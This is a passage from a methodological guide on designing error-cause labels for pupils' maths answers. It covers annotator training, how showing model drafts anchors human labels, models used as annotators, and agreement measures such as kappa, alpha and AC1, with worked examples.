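Without a rule of this kind, even a single list of categories can lead annotators to label similar errors differently. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), which sorts the errors of language models, gives finding an area instead of a perimeter as its example of a comprehension error. Its example of a conceptual error is using the formula for a circle's area to find the circumference. In both examples, the solver has found an area instead of the length of a boundary. The circle example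 assumes that we know what the solver was trying to find, but an annotator has to work that out.

### Boundary rules for agent failures

Li and colleagues offer a good model for wording such rules. They label each failure by its type, the stage of the work at which it arose, the ability involved, and whether the agent or something outside it was responsible. Their rules are condensed below.

| Decision | Rule | Examples |
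|---|---|---|
| Which stage? | Choose the stage where the evidence shows that the defect entered. Otherwise choose the stage where it first became visible | A misunderstood goal that leads to wrong output belongs to goal interpretation. A wrong final answer after correct work belongs to the last stage |
| Planning or execution? | Separate choices made while planning from actions, feedback and recovery while running | A bad tool choice in the plan is a planning failure. The right tool with malformed arguments is an execution failure |
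| Which ability? | Separate decisions from actions, and memory from monitoring and recovery | Choosing the wrong algorithm is reasoning. A malformed command is action. Repeating a failed attempt is self-regulation |
| Who or what was responsible? | Choose "agentic" for avoidable behaviour by the agent, "non-agentic" for outside conditions, and "mixed" if both contributed materially or the evidence doesn't settle it | Wrong arguments are agentic. A service outage is non-agentic. A malformed reply that the agent also failed to check is mixed |
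| How specific a type? | Choose the most specific type the evidence supports. Use a general label only if responsibility is clear and the type isn't | Revisit a general label if logs, comments or a later fix reveal the mechanism |

Most of these rules depend on something an annotator can look up, such as whether the bad choice was already in the plan. The rule on stages also has a fallback for incomplete evidence. The examples show neighbouring cases side by side, which helps more than showing a typical case of each category, because annotators rarely disagree about typical cases.

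A failed tool call shows why the rules are necessary. The agent may have invented an argument, the outside service may have been down, or the service may have returned a malformed reply that the agent didn't check. A user would see much the same failure in each case, but an engineer would have to fix a different problem.

The label "mixed" is flawed because it covers both failures with two causes and failures whose cause is unclear. Only ten of the 1,196 GitHub failures received it, so the confusion had little effect there, but unclear causes are common in schoolwork and need their own label. "Avoidable" is also open to dispute, since people will differ on how much checking to expect of an agent. The general labels were clearly useful. The one for outside causes was the third most common type on GitHub, with 77 failures that annotators would otherwise have had to force into a more specific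 category.

### Choices that shape the whole list

When a solution contains several errors, annotators need to know which one to label. For ErrorRadar, they found the first wrong step and categorised that one. *MathAgent* (2025), which uses the same five categories, includes this rule in its task definition. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* instead uses the most critical mistake leading to the wrong answer. Annotators will probably agree more easily on the first error than on the most critical one, but the first error may be harmless. For example, if a pupil calculating a perimeter writes metres instead of centimetres and then multiplies the sides instead of adding them, the unit error does not cause the wrong number.

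Jarmak's rule for agents is to label the first failure that materially changed the path to success. To test a candidate, the reviewer imagines that step done correctly, with everything before it unchanged, and asks whether the later failure could still have happened in the same way. Schoolwork needs a slightly different test. Suppose a pupil copies the sides of the rectangle as 6 and 5, then writes 6 + 5 + 6 + 5 = 23. Correcting only the addition gives 22, and correcting only the copying still leaves a slip in the addition. Neither correction produces the right answer, 20, so an annotator looking for a single error that made the answer wrong wouldn't find one. It works better to label the first error that changed the final answer, which here is the copying.

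With only one label per error, that pupil's slip in adding still goes unrecorded. *A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education* (2026) adds a "hybrid" category for such cases to its three basic ones, which cover misunderstood context, misread images and faulty computation. But three basic categories can combine in four ways, and a reader can't tell from "hybrid" which combination occurred. Jarmak allows several descriptive tags but only one primary cause, which is used for counting. This also suits benchmarks where a model must match a single category, because they need a single reference label, and the extra tags remain available for analysis. Keeping a primary cause also makes agreement simpler to measure than it would be for several labels at once.

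Builders also have to decide whether to label symptoms or underlying causes. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production*, criticise labels such as "Missing Preposition" because they don't show whether the learner had trouble with a phrasal verb, a prepositional phrase or something else. A teacher needs to know that to give useful feedback. But symptoms are easier to agree on because they are visible in the text. It makes sense to have annotators describe the symptom in a sentence before choosing a cause. If two annotators disagree, a reviewer can then tell whether they saw different symptoms or inferred different causes from the same one. ScratchMath's explanations could serve as these descriptions, and the one for the brick ("answered in grams without converting") already describes the symptom.

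Coyne and colleagues' list has 81 tags in six collections, such as grammar and vocabulary. They chose names that English teachers would know, often from textbook indexes, so that a tag can lead a learner to the right lesson. The hierarchy lets them analyse results by collection or switch off some tags to give more focused feedback.

Fine categories need a lot of data. Coyne and colleagues' pilot had 456 items, fewer than six per tag on average. ScratchMath has seven categories, but just two of its middle-school items are logical reasoning errors, so a model can only score 0%, 50% or 100% on them. Finer tags also don't always help. When Coyne and colleagues had GPT-4o write feedback for learners, teachers rated the feedback about 4.5 out of 5 whether the model received tags from their list, tags from either of two other lists, or no tags. The model also saw the corrected sentence, which may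 have made the tags redundant.

A hierarchy is a good compromise if annotators may stop at the broad level when the evidence doesn't support a finer label. Sometimes a separate question is better than more categories. For example, Coyne and colleagues ask separately whether an error breaks a general rule of English or concerns one particular expression. Building that distinction into the tags could have doubled the number of tags.

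Finally, annotators need a way to say that they can't tell. Without one, they will guess, and nobody will be able to distinguish the guesses from the other labels. *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2023) gives models a list of pupils' errors with two useful extra options. One is "none of the above", with space for a different description. The other is "Not sure, but I'm going to try to diagnose the student", which records doubt but still demands a diagnosis. Jarmak instead allows a verdict of "unresolved" and requires the reviewer to name the missing observation that would have settled it. This requirement should also discourage annotators from using the option to rush through difficult items. "None of the above" should remain a separate choice, because it shows that the list lacks a suitable category, even when there is enough evidence to identify the error.

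### Likely overlaps in ScratchMath

Song and colleagues name their seven categories in the paper without defining them, although the teachers may have had fuller definitions. The overlaps below are inferred from the category names, not reported by Song and colleagues, and the rules are suggestions.

| Categories | An error that could fit both | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation; attention and detail | 7 × 8 = 54, from a pupil who gets 7 × 8 right elsewhere | If a line of arithmetic is false, choose calculation, whatever the suspected reason |
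| Transcription; attention and detail | The working ends in 36 and the pupil enters 63 | If the pupil copied a number and the two versions differ, choose transcription |
| Problem comprehension; attention and detail | The brick's weight in grams | If the pupil didn't meet a requirement stated in the question, choose problem comprehension |
| Procedural; conceptual knowledge | 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 | If the pupil used a false rule, choose conceptual knowledge. If the rule is right but a step is missing or out of order, choose procedural |

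Most of the trouble comes from "attention and detail", which describes a state of mind, whereas "calculation" and "transcription" describe something visible on the page. A pupil can miscalculate because of inattention, so an annotator could defend either label. Under the suggested rules, "attention and detail" would cover only omissions from the pupil's own work, such as finding both solutions of an equation and entering only one. The category currently has only 82 of the 1,720 items. If few remained under the new rules, it would be better to drop the category and ask annotators separately whether the sheet shows that the pupil can do this kind of step correctly.

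"Procedural error" also has a translation problem. Its Chinese name on the *ScratchMath* dataset card is 答题技巧错误, literally "answering-technique error". Someone reading the English name would probably think of a pupil who does the steps of long division in the wrong order, but the Chinese name could also suggest poor exam technique, such as giving an answer in the wrong form. A researcher who tests models with the English names may therefore be asking them a different question from the one the teachers answered. Because *ScratchMath* gives credit only for an exact match, a model could diagnose the error correctly and still be marked wrong.

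### A template for a guideline entry

Each category needs an entry with the same parts in the same order. The example below is for problem comprehension errors.

| Part | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | One sentence on what the pupil did and what the annotator must see | The pupil answered a different question from the one set, and the working shows this |
| Include | Common forms of the error | Finding an area instead of a perimeter and calling it an area; finding how many are left instead of how many were sold |
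| Exclude | Similar errors, with the category each belongs to | A number copied wrongly from the question (transcription); a false formula for the quantity requested (conceptual knowledge) |
| Boundary rule | The evidence that decides between this category and its closest neighbour, and what to do without it | If the pupil labels the result as a different quantity, choose problem comprehension. If the pupil states a false formula, choose conceptual knowledge. If neither appears, choose "cannot be determined" |
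| Clear example | An item that fits, with the deciding evidence | Asked for the perimeter of a 6-by-4 rectangle, the pupil writes "area = 24 cm²" |
| Borderline example | An item that almost fits, with its correct label and the reason | The pupil writes only 6 × 4 = 24. Choose "cannot be determined", and note that another perimeter question by the same pupil might settle it |

The entry for conceptual knowledge errors should repeat this boundary rule word for word, so that annotators reach the same label whichever of the two entries they consult.

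## Choosing and training annotators, and whether to show them a model's draft

A good guideline entry specifies what evidence separates a misread question from a false formula, but annotators still have to find that evidence in a pupil's crossed-out working. To do this, they need to know the mathematics, which methods pupils of that age learn, and how those pupils usually go wrong. For example, if a pupil works out 52 − 38 by writing 2, 12 and 14, an annotator who knows the method will see that the pupil counted up from 38 to 40 and then to 52. Someone who learned to subtract in columns may see stray numbers and wrongly diagnose an error.

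### Teachers, graduate students and authors

Practising teachers are the obvious choice, and ScratchMath, MathCog and DrawEduMath all used them. One drawback of their experience is that a teacher who has marked hundreds of perimeter questions may decide what a pupil did as soon as they see the answer 24, and look at the working only for confirmation. The teacher will usually be right if the pupil made the common error, but will mislabel a pupil who reached 24 by adding one side too many.

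Graduate students are often easier to recruit than teachers and more used to applying a written category set. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study of why multimodal models often do worse when text is given as an image, used two annotators with graduate degrees in computer science or a related field to help sort the models' errors. They had done this kind of labelling before and knew the subjects the test questions covered, a background that suits labelling models' errors. For schoolwork, graduate students could transcribe the handwriting and mark the first wrong line, and teachers could then label the cause.

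The benchmark's authors know best what each category is for, so they are good at writing examples, but they shouldn't be the only annotators. Suppose two authors agreed that any mistake with units counts as problem comprehension but never wrote this down. They will both give the brick problem answered in grams that label, while a teacher who has only the guideline may call it a calculation error. The authors' high agreement then depends on a rule that is missing from the guideline.

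An easy way to check a guideline is to have an outsider label items using only that guideline. If its writers agree with each other on 90% of items but with the outsider on 65%, the disputed items will probably show which rules are missing.

No study seems to have compared teachers, graduate students and authors on the same schoolwork, so the choice rests mostly on arguments like these. A sensible arrangement is to have teachers do the labeling and authors write the examples, with at least one annotator who did not help design the categories.

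### Calibration before the pilot

Organisations that score large exams have long trained people for a similar job. In the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), for example, scorers learn to mark pupils' written answers by studying samples that experts have already scored. Anchor papers illustrate each score, other samples serve as practice, and scorers may have to pass a qualifying set before they start. For error causes, the procedure could run as follows:

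1. The annotator studies the guideline with a trainer, who goes through the anchor items. These are clear and borderline examples of every category, each with an expert's label and reason.
2. The annotator labels 10 to 20 practice items alone and writes down the evidence for each label.
3. The trainer reveals the experts' labels and reasons for the practice items, and the two discuss every difference. They also discuss right labels with wrong reasons. An annotator may choose problem comprehension for "area = 24 cm²" because pupils often mix up area and perimeter, and not because this pupil wrote "area". That annotator will probably mislabel the next pupil, who wrote only 6 × 4 = 24.
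4. The annotator labels a qualifying set of new items without help. Anyone who falls short gets more training and a different set.
5. Those who pass join the pilot rounds.

A scoring guide defines what an exam score means, but a pupil's error has a cause whether or not the experts can identify it. The experts' labels for error causes may therefore be wrong, and annotators trained on them will learn the mistakes.

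A medical study shows how unreliable such labels can be. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists separately grade 50 knee X-rays for arthritis on a five-grade scale. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.18. After discussing the disputed cases, they put 23 of the 50 images in a grade that the study treats as indeterminate. Because they settled each case by discussion rather than by a fixed rule, images with the same initial grades could also get different final grades. An annotator who studied those final grades as anchors could learn contradictory lessons.

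Experts should label the anchor and qualifying items separately before discussing them, and the qualifying set should contain only items they agreed on before the discussion. Some of those items should have the label "cannot be determined", so that annotators don't learn to expect an identifiable cause for every error.

The qualifying set also needs difficult items. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, chose their check questions from those on which trial annotators had agreed most. In one dataset, 13 or 14 of 15 people gave the same answer on these questions. Such questions catch people who haven't read the instructions, but they don't test whether someone can handle a borderline case.

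*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) describes a more selective test, in which the researchers compared 230 crowdworkers' labels with their own team's and invited 50 of the workers to continue. This screens out careless workers, but if the team's labels depend on unwritten assumptions, it also favours people who share those assumptions.

Small qualifying sets misclassify many annotators. Suppose the set has 20 items and the pass mark is 16. An annotator who would get 65% right in the long run passes about one time in eight. One who would get 85% right fails about one time in six. Giving a second set to everyone who scores between, say, 14 and 17 would correct many of these mistakes with little extra work.

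### How much time drafts save

Song and colleagues used GPT-4o's drafts to reduce the teachers' workload. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have timed people with and without such drafts, but none used pupils' errors.

In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) had 18 people mark and label events in surveillance videos. Each person labelled five videos with drafts and five without. *AnnoABSA* (2026) presents a tool for labelling opinions in text. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) includes a small trial in which two people labelled emotions. Schroeder and colleagues had crowdworkers choose themes for excerpts from community conversations.

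| Study | Time without drafts | Time with drafts | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AnnoABSA* | 34.8 seconds per example | 24.2 seconds | Only eight paired comparisons |
| Gutiérrez and colleagues | 190 seconds per video | 146 seconds | The drafts came from an image-and-text matching system, not a language model |
| *Divide, Cache, Conquer* | About 50% longer than with drafts | Not stated in seconds | Two annotators, who worked with drafts first |
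| Schroeder and colleagues | 54 seconds per annotation | 66 to 79 seconds | Annotators with drafts also had to rate them |

Drafts seem to save most time when the work is partly mechanical. Adjusting the ends of a video segment is quicker than drawing it from scratch, but an annotator who properly checks a proposed cause still has to read the pupil's working. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment by Rehbein and colleagues on FrameNet, a scheme that records the kind of situation each word evokes. Choosing those labels takes a lot of judgement, and drafts from an automatic labeller had no statistically significant effect on how long it took.

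### What drafts do to the labels

Drafts can also lead annotators to accept labels they would not have chosen on their own, which is called anchoring. Schroeder and colleagues ran the clearest test of this, a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators. In its main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, choosing from 20 themes. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text with a note that AI had produced them, or already highlighted on the form.

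Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. Annotators applied one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, to 4 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with plain-text suggestions.

Showing annotators a model's draft can inflate that model's benchmark score. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against labels people had made without help, its average F1 was 0.47. The same output scored 0.79 against labels made with GPT-4's text suggestions, because the suggestions had moved the labels closer to GPT-4's output. Builders should therefore avoid ranking the model that wrote the drafts alongside other models, or at least mark its score clearly.

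Teachers labelling a pupil's arithmetic may resist drafts better than these annotators did, because the annotators weren't specialists and themes in a conversation are more open to interpretation. But inaccurate drafts can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone followed inaccurate advice and got it wrong.

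Some of those experts might have changed their estimates after two weeks anyway. Still, in their final estimates they gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, but time pressure made all of them rely on it more, which is a reason not to pay annotators by the item.

Other results are more reassuring. Gutiérrez and colleagues found that drafts made annotators more consistent with one another and only slightly changed the variety of labels they used. In Rehbein and colleagues' experiment, drafts improved overall label quality, and annotators made the same kinds of mistakes with and without them. Belcavello and colleagues tested five FrameNet annotators, who used a wider variety of labels when revising a model's drafts than when starting from scratch, although they always worked without drafts first and on different sentences. Anchoring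 probably depends on how much annotators know and how easily they can tell from the item that a draft is wrong.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, and planted errors in some of the figures. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the definitions in the instructions. Everyone saw the AI's draft figures, so we don't know how many of the hard cases they would have got right without them.

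A model's draft that gives the wrong error cause is usually one of those hard cases. "The pupil confused area with perimeter" reads well and fits the answer 24, so an annotator can reject it only by applying the rule about what the pupil's working has to show.

Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the correct figure after each rejection. An annotation form has the same flaw if annotators can accept a draft with one click but must write a new explanation to change it. Asking for a line of evidence in both cases would make the effort more equal.

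An apparent gain in accuracy from drafts may come from the answer key used for scoring. Baltay and colleagues also had 51 school pupils judge the knee X-rays with and without an AI trained on labels from a public collection. The pupils' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI when scored against that collection's labels. When scored against the separate panel of readers, on the 27 images the panel considered clear, it rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. Using fewer images also made a real gain harder to detect. But a builder who measures the benefit of drafts against labels that came from the same model, or from people who saw its drafts, is likely to overestimate it.

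### Agreement between people who correct the same draft

Two annotators who correct the same draft can agree because both left it alone. Suppose each annotator simply accepts the draft on a share *a* of the items, and judges the rest properly. Let *d* be the chance that an annotator's own label would match the draft, and *b* the chance that two annotators would agree if neither saw it. If they accept drafts independently of each other, their expected agreement is

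*a*² + 2*a*(1 − *a*)*d* + (1 − *a*)²*b*.

The terms cover items where both accept the draft, where only one does, and where neither does. With *a* = 0.9, *d* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.6, the result is 90.6%. These two people would pass a 90% threshold, although they would agree on only 60% of items without drafts.

ScratchMath's teachers passed 90% agreement in their trials, but Song and colleagues don't say whether the trial questions came with model drafts. If the questions did, the figure partly measures how willing the teachers were to accept the drafts.

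Some evidence suggests that the teachers did not simply accept GPT-4o's drafts. When Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the finished benchmark, it chose the reference category for only 26.1% of the primary-school items and 22.0% of the middle-school ones, ranking 11th of 16 models on classification. If the teachers had kept most of its draft categories, it should have scored far higher, unless the drafting prompt was very different from the test prompt.

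The explanations are harder to judge. GPT-4o's matched the reference in 47.7% of primary-school items and 44.8% of middle-school ones, and a teacher could easily have changed a category but kept a plausible explanation. Song and colleagues could learn much more by comparing the saved drafts with the teachers' final versions.

### Testing for anchoring with a blind subset

Comparing drafts with final labels shows how often annotators changed the drafts, but not which labels they would have chosen without them. Finding that out requires annotators to label some items blind, without seeing the draft. A builder could draw 400 items at random and randomly split them in half. Every annotator labels one half blind and the other with drafts, and half of the annotators start with the blind items. This works even with two annotators, the number ScratchMath had for its middle-school questions, and nobody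 has to label the same item twice.

The model should write drafts for the blind items too, so that the builder can compare the two halves on agreement between annotators, agreement with the draft, and the number of items in each category. If annotators match the draft on 45% of blind items and 75% of items where they saw it, the drafts probably changed about three in ten labels. With 200 items in each half, the margin of error on that difference is roughly ten percentage points, so a much smaller trial would detect only the largest effects.

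A large difference may mean that the drafts made the labels worse, or that they helped annotators correct oversights. Experts can check which by reviewing a sample from both halves without knowing which labels came from annotators who saw drafts.

If the drafts do harm, builders can still use the model later in the process. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling multilingual text, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own first judgement. The output included some labels they had missed. This order loses most of the time saving, but every item gets a label made without the model's influence. Builders can also count how often annotators switched to the model's label, and how often experts think the switch was right.

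*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which deals with historical documents, shows reviewers two conflicting model outputs instead of a single suggestion, so they can't simply accept a draft. The method doesn't help when both models make the same mistake. For schoolwork, it may be best to have the model draft only a transcription of the student's working, because this takes time to type and the annotator can check it against the image.

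### Models as extra annotators

Some builders have models label items, either alongside people or instead of them. Sun and colleagues tested their categories of model errors by giving the same instructions to the two graduate annotators, GPT-5.2 and Claude. The two annotators produced one joint label per error. Kappa was 0.57 between the human labels and GPT-5.2's, 0.69 between the human labels and Claude's, and 0.64 between the two models' labels.

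These figures are moderately encouraging, but the sample was small. Sun and colleagues report 50 errors, although their percentages fit 44. Because the two people gave a joint label, we can't tell whether 0.57 reflects a weak annotator or categories that people would also disagree about. Sun and colleagues call the line between conceptual and reasoning errors the most contested. They also stated in their instructions that these two categories cover about 90% of errors, which could bias any annotator towards them.

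*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) relied more heavily on models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each labelled the failures in 1,821 records of agents attempting six kinds of task, such as text adventures and shopping. Their agreement (kappa) on the type of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64, depending on the task. These figures may overstate agreement, because both models started from the same rule-based draft and the figures include only failures that both models considered central and placed in largely the same steps.

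Huang and colleagues attribute the lowest results to more complex category lists. But the task with the most categories, 15, had a kappa of 0.525, so the number of categories can't be the whole explanation. A human expert settled the models' disagreements over central failures, but a mistake that both models made could easily have gone unnoticed.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between models to decide whether a category set is ready. Its system, AdaMAST, writes categories of failure from an agent's own records. Four models then label five new records per round, for up to five rounds, and the system accepts the set once the models' average pairwise kappa reaches 0.75. If kappa is lower, the system merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again.

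This 0.75 isn't comparable with a kappa between teachers who work alone, because the models first agree on which errors to consider and share decision rules and examples from earlier rounds. The target also applies only to three broad areas (the system as a whole, an agent's role, and the subject matter), so the panel can meet it while disagreeing about specific categories.

Cemri and colleagues say that passing shows the categories can be applied consistently, not that they are correct. They therefore also compared the panel's labels with experts' labels on an existing collection of agent records. The panel reached a kappa of 0.682 with the experts when it used AdaMAST's categories, and 0.516 when it used the collection's own hand-written categories. This comparison is much better evidence of correctness than agreement within the panel.

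Agreement between models on pupils' errors is most useful as a cheap test of the guideline. If two models given the same entry keep choosing different categories, the boundary rule may be unclear, and the builder can review it before paying teachers. If they agree, the rule may be clear, or the models may have learned the same habit from similar training data, such as attributing every answer of 24 to confusing area with perimeter.

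The builder can also use a model to choose which of the teachers' labels to review again, by picking those that differ from the model's. The builder should review a random sample of the matching labels too, because they will contain any mistakes that teachers and models share.

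## Measuring agreement between annotators

Suppose two teachers, A and B, separately label each of the same 100 wrong answers as a calculation error, a comprehension error (the pupil misread the question) or a concept error (the pupil misunderstood the mathematics). The counts below are invented. The diagonal, from 60 to 7, shows how many answers both teachers gave the same label.

| | B: calculation | B: comprehension | B: concept | A's total |
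|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: calculation | 60 | 3 | 2 | 65 |
| A: comprehension | 4 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| A: concept | 1 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| B's total | 65 | 20 | 15 | 100 |

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which both annotators chose the same label, here (60 + 10 + 7) / 100 = 77%. It is easy to understand, but two people who never looked at the answers would also agree sometimes, and how often depends on the number of categories and how often each is used. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two people labeling at random, who would agree on half the items if they used two categories equally often, and on a third if they used three. If both put 95% of items in one category and 5% in another, they would agree on 90.5%, so annotators who reached 90% on such a collection would be doing slightly worse than chance.

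Jacob Cohen's kappa, from the 1960 paper *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. To find P_e, we multiply the two annotators' shares for each category and add the results, which gives 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.485. Kappa is then (0.77 − 0.485) / (1 − 0.485), or about 0.55. By chance, the teachers would have disagreed on 51.5 items, but they disagreed on 23, about 55% fewer. This doesn't mean that 55% of the labels are correct.

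With this formula, the same percentage agreement can give very different values of kappa, depending on how common each category is. Song and colleagues report that agreement between ScratchMath's teachers passed 90% on 30 trial questions. If this refers to the seven categories, and the trial questions had the same mix of errors as the finished primary-school items, chance agreement would be about 24% and kappa about 0.87. If 28 of the 30 had been calculation errors and two transcription errors, 90% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.2.

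Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own proportion of items in each category. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, uses the average of the two annotators' proportions. Teachers A and B used each category the same number of times as each other, so both coefficients are 0.55. If A had used "concept" 25 times and "comprehension" 10 times, and B the reverse, with everything else unchanged, kappa would rise to 0.56 and pi would stay at 0.55. Kappa can therefore be slightly higher when annotators differ systematically, which is a reason to check each annotator's totals as well as the coefficient.

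### More annotators and missing labels

With three annotators, an item can have partial agreement. Joseph Fleiss's 1971 paper *Measuring Nominal Scale Agreement Among Many Raters* deals with this by counting pairs. If two teachers choose comprehension and one chooses concept, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. In general, Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, give the score for item *i* as

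P_i = Σ x_ic(x_ic − 1) / (J(J − 1)),

where J is the number of annotators, x_ic is the number who put item *i* in category *c*, and the sum runs over the categories. P_o is the average of these scores. P_e is the sum of the squared shares of all labels that went to each category, and the last step is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

Suppose a third teacher labels the same 100 answers. All three agree on 68, two of the three agree on 28, and all three differ on 4. P_o is then (68 + 28/3) / 100 = 0.773. If the overall shares are still 65%, 20% and 15%, Fleiss' kappa is 0.56.

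Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, despite its name. Artstein and Poesio prefer a single coefficient for all annotators to an average of the kappas for each pair. Each pair is still worth checking, because if annotators A and B have a kappa of 0.70 with each other but only 0.40 with C, C has probably understood a rule differently.

Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels for every item. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't, which makes it useful when, say, any two of five teachers label each page. It starts from disagreement:

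α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For the two teachers, D_o is 0.23. D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200 would differ, which is 0.518. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.23/0.518 = 0.556, compared with 0.553 for Cohen's kappa. The two measures are not quite equivalent, even for two annotators with no missing labels, because alpha pools the annotators' labels, as Scott's pi does, and makes a small correction for sample size. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, does call them equivalent in that case.

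*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) calculates alpha for an example with four annotators, 12 items and seven missing labels. One item has only a single label, which is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with. In an item with *m* labels, each pair gets a weight of 1/(*m* − 1), so that every remaining label counts once. Alpha for the example is 0.743. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposes alpha as the standard measure for this kind of work, and alpha's flexibility is a good argument for that.

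But alpha can't correct for annotators who skip the hard items. The teachers split between comprehension and concept on 13 answers. If B had left ten of those blank, alpha would have risen from 0.56 to 0.67. Annotators should record "cannot be determined" as a label, and builders should include it when they calculate alpha.

| Measure | When to use it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Always, alongside a coefficient | It ignores chance |
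| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators who both label every item | Differences in how often they use each category |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more labels per item, and the same number for each | It can hide one annotator who disagrees with the rest |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of annotators, with or without missing labels | Annotators who skip difficult items |

### What the total hides

Teachers A and B agree far more on some categories than on others. For a single category, we can double the number of items on which both chose it and divide by the total number of times either did. For calculation errors this gives 2 × 60 / (65 + 65), or 92%. The figure is 50% for comprehension errors and 47% for concept errors. (This is also the F1 score we would get by treating either teacher's labels as the answer key.)

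When one teacher chooses "comprehension" or "concept", the other agrees about half the time. Random labelling would give lower agreement, 20% for "comprehension" and 15% for "concept". But if A's labels became the reference labels, a model that diagnosed concept errors exactly as B does would get fewer than half of them right.

The teachers' main difficulty is telling these two categories apart. They agreed that 30 of the answers were not calculation errors. For those 30, they chose the same one of the two remaining categories 17 times, and chance alone would produce about 15 matches. Kappa for this distinction is 0.13. Thirty answers are too few to estimate kappa precisely, but the results give no good evidence that the teachers can make the distinction.

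A builder could raise kappa to 0.78 by merging comprehension and concept errors into one category. This would remove the 13 disagreements between the two, raising agreement to 90% and chance agreement to 54.5%. But the teachers would not have judged any answer better than before, and the benchmark could no longer test whether a model can distinguish a pupil who misread "perimeter" from one who doesn't know what a perimeter is.

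Weighted kappa is a compromise that counts some disagreements less than others. Kappa is 0.66 if mixing up comprehension and concept counts as half a disagreement, and 0.78 if it doesn't count at all, the same value as when the two categories are merged. Researchers often use weighted kappa for ordered scales, where a one-point difference is smaller than a three-point one. Causes of error have no such order, so the builder has to choose the weights, and should do so before seeing the results.

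Merging two causes is reasonable if pupils' pages rarely contain the evidence needed to separate them. The builder should then publish both figures, so that users know why the benchmark doesn't make the distinction.

### When one category dominates

In another hypothetical example, the teachers label 100 wrong answers from a worksheet of long multiplications, separating only calculation errors from all others. They both choose "calculation" for 90 answers and "other" for 2. They disagree on the remaining 8, with each teacher choosing "calculation" for 4 of them. They agree on 92% of the answers, more than in the merged example. But each teacher chose "calculation" 94 times, so chance agreement is 88.7% and kappa is 0.29.

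Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it occurs in real marking. Moons and Vandervieren describe three teachers who marked six pupils' answers to a geometry question by ticking feedback items. The teachers ticked the item for drawing a certain point correctly in nearly every case, and 88.9% of the pairs of judgements on that item agreed. Its kappa was only 0.438, because two of the teachers left the box empty for one pupil.

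Kilem Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats every label as if the annotator had assigned it at random, when most labels are considered judgements. Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps the form of kappa but replaces the chance term with

P_e = Σ p_c(1 − p_c) / (Q − 1),

where p_c is the share of all labels that went to category *c*, and Q is the number of categories. As one category comes to dominate, this term shrinks while kappa's grows. For the original 100 answers, chance agreement under AC1 is about 26% and the coefficient is 0.69. For the worksheet, AC1 is 0.91.

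*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 when more than 60% of items fall into one category, which would include the original 100 answers. That advice is risky for error-cause labels, because AC1 can be high even when annotators never agree on a rare category. Suppose both teachers had chosen "calculation error" for the two worksheet answers they agreed were "other." They would then agree on no "other" answers, and kappa would fall from 0.29 to −0.04, but AC1 would stay at 0.91. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also reports that AC1 remains very close to percentage agreement when all the agreement is on one of two outcomes.

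AC1 also rises when a builder adds categories that nobody uses. If the original two teachers had been offered seven categories and used only three, the same labels would have given an AC1 of 0.75 instead of 0.69, while kappa wouldn't have changed. Artstein and Poesio make this criticism of S, an older coefficient that assumes all categories are equally likely, and it applies to AC1 too.

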